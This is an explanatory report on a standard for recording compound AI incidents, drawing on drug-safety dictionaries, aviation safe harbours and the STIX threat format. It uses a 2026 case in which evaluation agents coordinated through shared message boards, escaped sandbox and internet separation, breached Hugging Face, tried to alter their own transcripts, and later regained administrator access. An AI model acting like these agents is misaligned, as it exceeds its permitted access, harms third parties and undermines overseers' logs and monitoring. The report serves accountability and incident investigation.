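Drug companies and regulators from Europe, Japan and the US began harmonising their requirements in 1990. One result was MedDRA, a medical dictionary released for general use in 1999, which arranges terms in five levels. A reporter can enter "heart attack" instead of the technical term, and the dictionary places it under "myocardial infarction" and, at a higher level, under "cardiac disorders". An analyst can then count either the specific event or the broad group.

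A separate standard, E2B, specifies the electronic file for each case. It lets the reporter mark a drug as a suspect, as something the patient was also taking at the time, or as interacting with another drug. It also has a worldwide case number and a field for linked reports. These features address several of the problems that compound AI events cause, including how to distinguish two systems that were both present from two that acted together.

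Regulators can compel adoption because they decide whether a drug may be sold, but adoption was still slow. The first E2B guideline appeared in 1997, but the US did not require companies to file their reports electronically until 2015. The US deadline for the third version, which dates from the early 2010s, was April 2026.

The result is a worldwide collection of tens of millions of reports that researchers can search for side effects too rare to appear in trials. Standard terms and file formats make these reports easier to combine, but they don't make busy doctors write them. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies and found a median under-reporting rate of 94 per cent.

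The comparison between drugs and AI is weakest on the product itself. A tablet has the same ingredients in every pharmacy, while an AI agent's behaviour depends on its model version, instructions, tools and permissions. Two reports that name the same model may therefore concern very different systems. MedDRA is revised twice a year even though human anatomy doesn't change, so a dictionary of AI failures would need frequent revision too, along with a record of which edition each reporter used.

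### Safe harbours and accountability

Safe harbours, the limited legal protection that GovAI wants governments to test, could reduce the financial incentive to hide incidents. If an incident carries a $1 million fine and outsiders would discover it one time in ten, a company without this protection would pay $1 million if it reported the incident, but an expected $100,000 if it stayed silent.

Lawmakers could add a penalty for concealment, reduce the fine for developers that report, or do both. If developers that report still paid the full fine, the added penalty would have to exceed $9 million to make silence the worse choice. If reporting reduced the fine to $250,000, an added penalty above $1.5 million would be enough. The example leaves out lawsuits and bad publicity, which a regulator cannot waive.

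Critics can object that companies would escape the consequences of careless work by confessing to it. Jay Clayton, who heads the White House task force, said of products that hack other organisations, "If your product does that, you are responsible." The task force has said it will not tolerate late reports, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, but it has not specified penalties. Without penalties, companies would gain little from a safe harbour, and the task force's warning would do little to discourage them from staying silent.

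Aviation supports the objection too. The FAA has a separate programme in which airlines that voluntarily disclose violations and correct them can avoid fines. In March 2007, Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed required inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft. An FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure although the airline was still flying the planes. FAA inspectors exposed this, and Southwest agreed in 2009 to pay $7.5 million. The protection had allowed Southwest to continue the violation because the supervisor did not insist that the airline correct it.

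Wei and Heim conclude that one system rarely serves both learning and accountability, which suggests giving the two jobs to different bodies. A neutral organisation could collect reports of near misses and publish lessons, while a regulator handled serious harm. The neutral organisation would need a narrow legal duty to pass on evidence of continuing danger. Otherwise, its staff could know that an agent still had access to somebody's server and be unable to warn the owner.

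The best safe harbour would reduce fines for the event but leave victims free to claim compensation. A company would lose the protection if it hid evidence, failed to notify those affected, or did not try to fix the cause before it led to a second incident. Under such a rule, OpenAI could have reported the notes in its package service in May at little legal risk. If it had then left the service open, it could not have used that report to reduce a penalty for what its agents did in July.

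## What a shared record of a compound event would contain

Legal protection might have persuaded OpenAI to report the notes in its package service in May 2026. The report would still have been of little use unless somebody could later connect it to the outage in July and the break-in at Hugging Face. No existing form has all the fields needed to make that connection, but most of those fields appear in at least one scheme.

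### Ten elements and their sources

A shared record could combine ten elements. METR contributes the idea that companies should systematically log misbehaviour and trace its apparent motives back to training and deployment, as reported in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

| Element | What the reporter enters | Main sources |
|---|---|---|
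| Systems, versions and parties | Every model, agent and shared service, and who built it, ran it or suffered from it | Nannini and colleagues; NIST's May workshop |
| Contributing conditions | Each condition as a separate entry | METR's proposals; Li and colleagues |
| Links between conditions | Type, direction and confidence | Darius and colleagues; the STIX format |
| Safeguards that failed together | Each safeguard and any component they shared | Bieringer and colleagues; the EU code of practice |
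| Instructed and uninstructed actions | Each significant action and who, if anyone, directed it | NIST, NSA and CISA |
| Actual and potential harm | What happened, and what could foreseeably have happened | The OECD framework; GovAI |
| Times | Event, first warning, detection, notice to those affected, publication | Reporting laws; the delays at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Evidence and confidence | The logs, who examined them and how, with inferences kept separate | NIST, NSA and CISA; Eurasia Review |
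| Safety-case claim | The claim that the event contradicts | Proposals for dynamic safety cases |
| Links to other reports | Their identifiers and how they are connected | Bieringer and colleagues; the E2B drug-safety standard |

The record should identify the model's checkpoint (a saved copy from training), because the model's name is not enough to identify a version. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all work with the family of research models behind the breach, but on 29 July they found another checkpoint still running. The record should also identify the agent's tools and permissions.

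The record should limit what counts as potential harm, because reporters could otherwise enter a catastrophe for every event. The US agencies' test for a near miss, a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk, would work here too. Reporters should also name whatever prevented the worse outcome, so that readers can judge how close the event came to it.

An empty field can mean that nobody knows the answer, that the company is withholding it, or that the question doesn't apply. A reader needs to know which, so the form should offer all three as answers.

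### Five types of link

- **Trigger:** one event or condition starts another.
- **Shared cause:** two or more failures have the same origin.
- **Amplification:** one event or condition makes another larger, faster or more likely without starting it. Two events can amplify each other.
- **Coincidence:** conditions with separate origins are present together, and the harm needs all of them.
- **Accumulation:** many similar effects, each tolerable alone, add up to harm.

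Triggers and amplification cover the cascades and feedback loops in the diagrams by Darius and colleagues. The idea of shared causes comes from reliability engineering. Coincidence resembles the multivariate events in the climate typology, and accumulation covers the gradual harms that Gomez and colleagues found hard to assess.

Reporters will confuse triggering with amplification unless they have a rule. They could ask whether the second event would have begun when it did without the first. If not, the first event triggered it. If it would have begun anyway but been smaller or slower, the first event amplified it. Reporters who can't tell should be able to choose "related, type unknown".

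Pairs of coders should try the five types on past events before any regulator makes them compulsory.

### Why links need fields of their own

Links should be recorded separately from the main text, where reporters often describe them now, so that somebody can withdraw a link without rewriting the reports it connects. A link can be wrong even if both reports are right. For example, OpenAI is sure that its agents built message boards in both May and July, but it only infers that the main research model picked up the habit in training.

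Cybersecurity teams already store links separately from the things they connect. They exchange information about attacks in STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), a format maintained by the standards organisation OASIS. One STIX object might describe a piece of malware and another a pattern for detecting it. A third object, a relationship of type "indicates", links the pattern to the malware.

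In the STIX 2.0 specification, some facts are kept inside an object because they are an inherent part of it, and *1.4 Overview* gives the object's creator as an example. The same approach would suit AI incidents. A report would include who filed it, while the claim that it concerns the same event as another report would be recorded separately because it is open to dispute.

According to Maltego's *STIX 2 Relationship Objects*, a relationship object has fields for its type, description, source, target, creator's confidence and outside references. It can also have markings that restrict who may see it, so a regulator could keep the link between two reports confidential even if both reports were public.

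STIX also has problems that an AI format should avoid, such as confusing link directions. The label "A derived-from B" reads as though A is based on B, but the definition in *3.5 Common Relationships* says that the target, B, is based on the source, A. Two careful people could easily enter the same link in opposite directions, so every link type needs a worked example.

Another problem is that each relationship connects only two objects. In a version of the schema published by lmodel, a relationship cannot have another relationship as its source or target. This makes it awkward to record that three conditions caused harm only in combination. An AI format could solve this by giving the combination its own entry and linking each condition to it. Eight conditions would then need eight links, whereas connecting every pair would take 28 and still not show that all eight were necessary.

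Users may also want link types that aren't on the list. An early draft, OASIS's *STIX2.0 Draft1 Objects*, let them invent their own. That is convenient for the reporter, but if one company writes "caused" and another writes "led to", someone has to match up the terms before counting the links. A fixed list with room for a description would be better for AI incidents.

When OASIS published STIX 2.1 as a standard, 11 organisations, including IBM and the US agency CISA, had provided statements of use. This is good evidence that software can exchange links in this form, but not that people will agree on which links to enter.

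### Agent identifiers and logs

Anyone checking a link needs evidence that the same agent, account or file was involved at both ends. In July, OpenAI's agents chose their own names. The one that started the main message board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. A later agent with the same task adopted a similar name and organised much of the work. METR's investigators thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in a project until their third visit to OpenAI, when they learned it was a name.

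A log that recorded only the credential could not show which agent had made a request either, because many of OpenAI's research workloads used the same credential for the package service.

Operators could instead give every run a unique identifier. Their internal records would link it to the model checkpoint, the task, the sandbox, the permissions and any agent that had launched the run. Outsiders would see only a random string, which they could quote to the operator without knowing any of these details. This could provide the reliable attribution that GovAI wants governments to require.

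Suppose an agent reaches a victim through a package service. An investigator could check the connection in three steps:

1. The agent's log shows a request to the service, with the identifier and the time.
2. The service's log shows the same identifier and the request it sent onward.
3. The victim's log shows that request arriving.

If one of these logs is missing, investigators can only infer the connection. The July agents sent traffic through several outside services, most of which would probably have dropped an identifier. An agent could also impersonate another by stealing its credentials. Identifiers therefore help most when each service keeps logs that the agents cannot access.

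The July agents tried to change their own transcripts. METR found successful small-scale alterations in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, whereas OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Both could be true if those logs were separate from the copies the agents altered. A shared record should include both findings and state which copy each investigator examined.

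Companies also have to keep logs long enough to investigate an event. OpenAI's agents wrote their first known file to the package service on 20 April at 07:59 UTC. If OpenAI had deleted logs after 90 days, a typical period, it would have lost the log entry for that file on 19 July at 07:59, about four hours before the alert that led it to the breach. Once a report is filed, companies should therefore stop deleting its logs and the logs behind every linked report.

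Investigators can't rely on repeating the event in place of a record, because an AI system may behave differently under similar conditions. ExecutiveGov reports that participants at NIST's May workshop discussed how to trace activity across agents' workflows and wanted tighter control of the accounts and permissions that agents use. EU standards on logging by AI systems were still drafts in early 2026, according to Nannini and colleagues.

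### The record for the Hugging Face breach

The reports by OpenAI, METR and Hugging Face contain enough to fill in most of the record. Hugging Face's later forensic timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), gives the time of the last action the company could reconstruct.

| Field | Entry | Unknown, withheld or uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Shared identifier | None | No organisation has assigned one |
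| Reporters | Hugging Face (affected party), OpenAI (operator), METR (outside investigator) | – |
| Systems and versions | An internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, the ExploitGym evaluation, the Artifactory package service | Research model's name and checkpoint withheld |
| Other parties | JFrog, which makes Artifactory; a customer of the cloud company Modal; a user of a storage service | Name of the storage service withheld |
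| Contributing conditions | Unsolvable tasks, persistent models, a shared service, missing filters, unresolved warnings, exposed credentials | How much each contributed is unknown |
| Safeguards that failed together | Separation between agents and separation from the internet | – |
| Instructed actions | Exploiting flaws in the assigned test targets | – |
| Uninstructed actions | Messaging other agents, reaching the internet, entering Hugging Face's systems | Motive disputed |
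| Actual harm | Agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face production workers, took credentials and four private code repositories, and reached five customer datasets | Cost of the response unknown |
| Potential harm | Tampering with Hugging Face's software: agents opened a draft code change, but nobody merged it | Inferred |
| First known precursor | 20 April, 07:59 UTC: an agent writes a file to the package service | Earlier activity possible |
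| First warning | Around 26 May: an OpenAI team sees message-board activity and forbidden internet access | Exact time unknown |
| Breach | 11 July, 04:38 UTC (first confirmed leak of server secrets) to 13 July, 14:14 UTC | Some actions may be missing |
| Detection | Hugging Face: about 13 July. OpenAI: alert on 19 July, connection to the breach on 20 July | Hugging Face's first disclosure gives no exact time |
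| Notice | Hugging Face to the public on 16 July, OpenAI to Hugging Face on 20 July and to the public on 21 July | Date of OpenAI's notice to the EU unclear |
| Evidence | About 17,600 reconstructed actions, 1,300 transcripts and 70,000 messages and files | Strong on what the agents did, weaker on why |
| Safety-case claim | Agents in separate sandboxes cannot contact each other or reach the internet | Implied, since no safety case for the run is public |

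The links go in a separate table. The confidence ratings are judgements based on the published evidence, and OpenAI might rate some links differently.

| From | Type | To | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared package service | Shared cause | Failure of both kinds of separation | High |
| Unsolvable tasks | Trigger | Agents' search for help and other routes | Moderate |
| Message board | Amplification, in both directions | Attack on Hugging Face | High |
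| Missing production filters | Coincidence | Unsolvable tasks | Moderate |
| Requests from many agents | Accumulation | Package service outage of 4 July | High |
| First message board, in May | Amplification, through training | New message board of 8 July | Low to moderate |
| Secrets that agents left in the package service | Trigger | Renewed administrator access at OpenAI on 19 July | High |
| Agents' use of Hugging Face on 26 May | No link found | July breach | Not rated, as OpenAI has no evidence of a link |

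A record should state which event contributed to which, because a checkbox marked "related" would not show this. In the entry for 19 July, the attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure did not contribute to the Hugging Face breach, but agents running a different model used secrets left over from the earlier activity to regain administrator access.

The record would also include the fact that OpenAI looked for a connection with the events of 26 May and found none. Other investigators would then know that someone had checked, and could reopen the question if new logs appeared.

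Giving each shared resource an identifier would clear up some apparent contradictions between reports. OpenAI says the first message after the package service was rebuilt came at 16:01 UTC on 8 July, while METR says the main board started that evening. METR also mentions another board that agents had set up about five hours earlier, so the two reports are probably describing different boards.

### Joining two companies' reports

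Hugging Face would have had to enter "unknown" for the model in its first account, published on 16 July, although the attacking system seemed to be built on a tool for security research. In its first report on the alert of 19 July, OpenAI could have named the evaluation involved, but it did not yet know that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

The credentials that the two companies matched on 20 July were evidence that the attacks were linked, but not proof, because several attackers can obtain the same stolen credential. However, Hugging Face had also found the network name of OpenAI's package service and the same outside storage account. Unrelated attacks are very unlikely to have all three in common.

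In a shared system, either company could then have added a "part of the same event" link, dated 20 July and citing the three matches. Both reports would keep their identifiers and original wording, and the combined event would get a third identifier so that analysts counted it once. Hugging Face could add a new version of its report whose model field pointed to OpenAI's entry.

This link type would be new, because the common STIX relationships don't quite fit. "Duplicate-of" is wrong when each report contains facts that the other lacks, and "related-to" is too vague. "Derived-from" would suit METR's report, which relied on transcripts from OpenAI. Recording that dependence would help readers see that agreement between METR and OpenAI is weaker evidence than agreement between OpenAI and Hugging Face, which had its own platform logs.

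Neither company should put a working credential in a shared record. They could compare cryptographic hashes, which are codes computed from the credentials. The same credential always produces the same hash, but nobody can practically work backwards from the hash to a long random credential. (This would not protect a short password, because an attacker could try every likely one.)

A shared record could use existing identifiers to link reports from other companies. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, notes that JFrog's release notes for Artifactory list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI. Each has a CVE number, the standard public identifier for a software flaw. OpenAI could cite those numbers to link its account of the breach to JFrog's fixes.

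### A small core with optional modules

Few people could fill in the whole record on the first day, and most victims never could. Seven fields would be enough for a mandatory core:

1. a permanent identifier, which the system assigns
2. the reporter's role
3. a description of what happened
4. the systems and parties involved, as far as the reporter knows
5. when it happened and when the reporter noticed
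6. any actual harm
7. links to other reports, which other people can add later

This is close to the six required fields in the FLARE-AI form by Zhu and colleagues. Someone could have written a report on the stray note of 12 May in a few minutes, stating that an agent in a training run used the package service at 17:06 UTC to ask other agents for a missing file, with no known harm. Whoever handled the alert of 27 June could then have linked to that report.

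The other elements would go into optional modules on conditions and their links, safeguards and safety-case claims, agents' actions, potential harm, and evidence. Regulators could require frontier developers to complete some modules, since they have the logs to do so.

Supporters of the five views would probably disagree about the modules more than the core. The table infers their positions from their published arguments.

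| View | Would accept | Would question or reject |
|---|---|---|
| One common record | The core and the links between reports | Compulsory modules that discourage the public from reporting |
| Different formats for different events | Links between reports, and a module on agents' actions | One set of questions about evidence for every kind of event |
| Classification by interaction | The five types of link | Leaving them optional, and having no separate types for herding or collusion |
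| Safety cases | The claim affected and the safeguards that failed together | General categories that ignore how a particular system works |
| Developers' own formats for now | Dates, systems and basic facts | Fixed types of link, and compulsory reports of near misses |

All five groups could probably accept links between reports, because two people can agree that their reports describe the same event without agreeing on what caused it. The types of link between conditions are more contentious, and a first reporter will often lack the evidence to choose one. It would be sensible to leave that module to investigators, who can complete it weeks later.

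### Maintaining the categories

Somebody has to decide when to add a type of link or change a definition. For STIX, an OASIS technical committee with members from companies, government agencies and universities does this. The corrections in OASIS's *STIX Version 2.1* (2025) added "legal" to the list of industry sectors and restored "incident" as a missing type of report. They left the conformance requirements unchanged, so software that already met the standard still met it.

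NIST plans to set up a "community of interest" on AI incident management with members from government, industry, academia and standards organisations, according to ExecutiveGov. That group could test new categories on real incidents, but authorities elsewhere may not want a US agency to control the final list. The OECD is better suited to maintain the core, since its framework already has international support and the European Commission wants to align its own rules with the OECD's. A technical committee like the one for STIX could maintain the modules, which will need to change more often.

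Investigators could settle some disputed links. In September 2026, Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill to create a five-member federal board that would investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging AI risks but not regulate companies. If Congress passes the bill, the board's findings could confirm or correct links that developers entered themselves.

Older records need to stay understandable when the categories change. MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques, has fields for the format version, an entry's old identifiers, and whether the entry is obsolete. If the format version is missing, software defaults to 2.0.0. An AI taxonomy could adopt the same practices and never reuse an identifier, so that a label from 2026 would still have only one meaning in 2036.

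Merging two categories is easy because every old record can move to the new one, but splitting a category is harder. Suppose the first edition has one type called "shared cause", and the second divides it into "shared component" and "shared training data". If the first year has 40 records of shared causes, and the second has 25 of shared components and 20 of shared training data, analysts can compare 40 with 45, but they can't compare 40 with 25 and conclude that shared components became a smaller problem. A translation table can convert the new labels into the old one, but someone has to reread the 40 older reports to give them the new labels. That person should add the new label with their name and the date, and leave the original in place.

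The facts in a record will change too. Dubach recounts in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI updated its report to include limited use of four accounts on outside services, and later added that its Astra model had not been involved. Dubach argues that such changes are a reporting failure only if a company makes them silently. A shared record should therefore keep every earlier version, including the one from 16 July in which Hugging Face did not yet know whose agents had attacked it.
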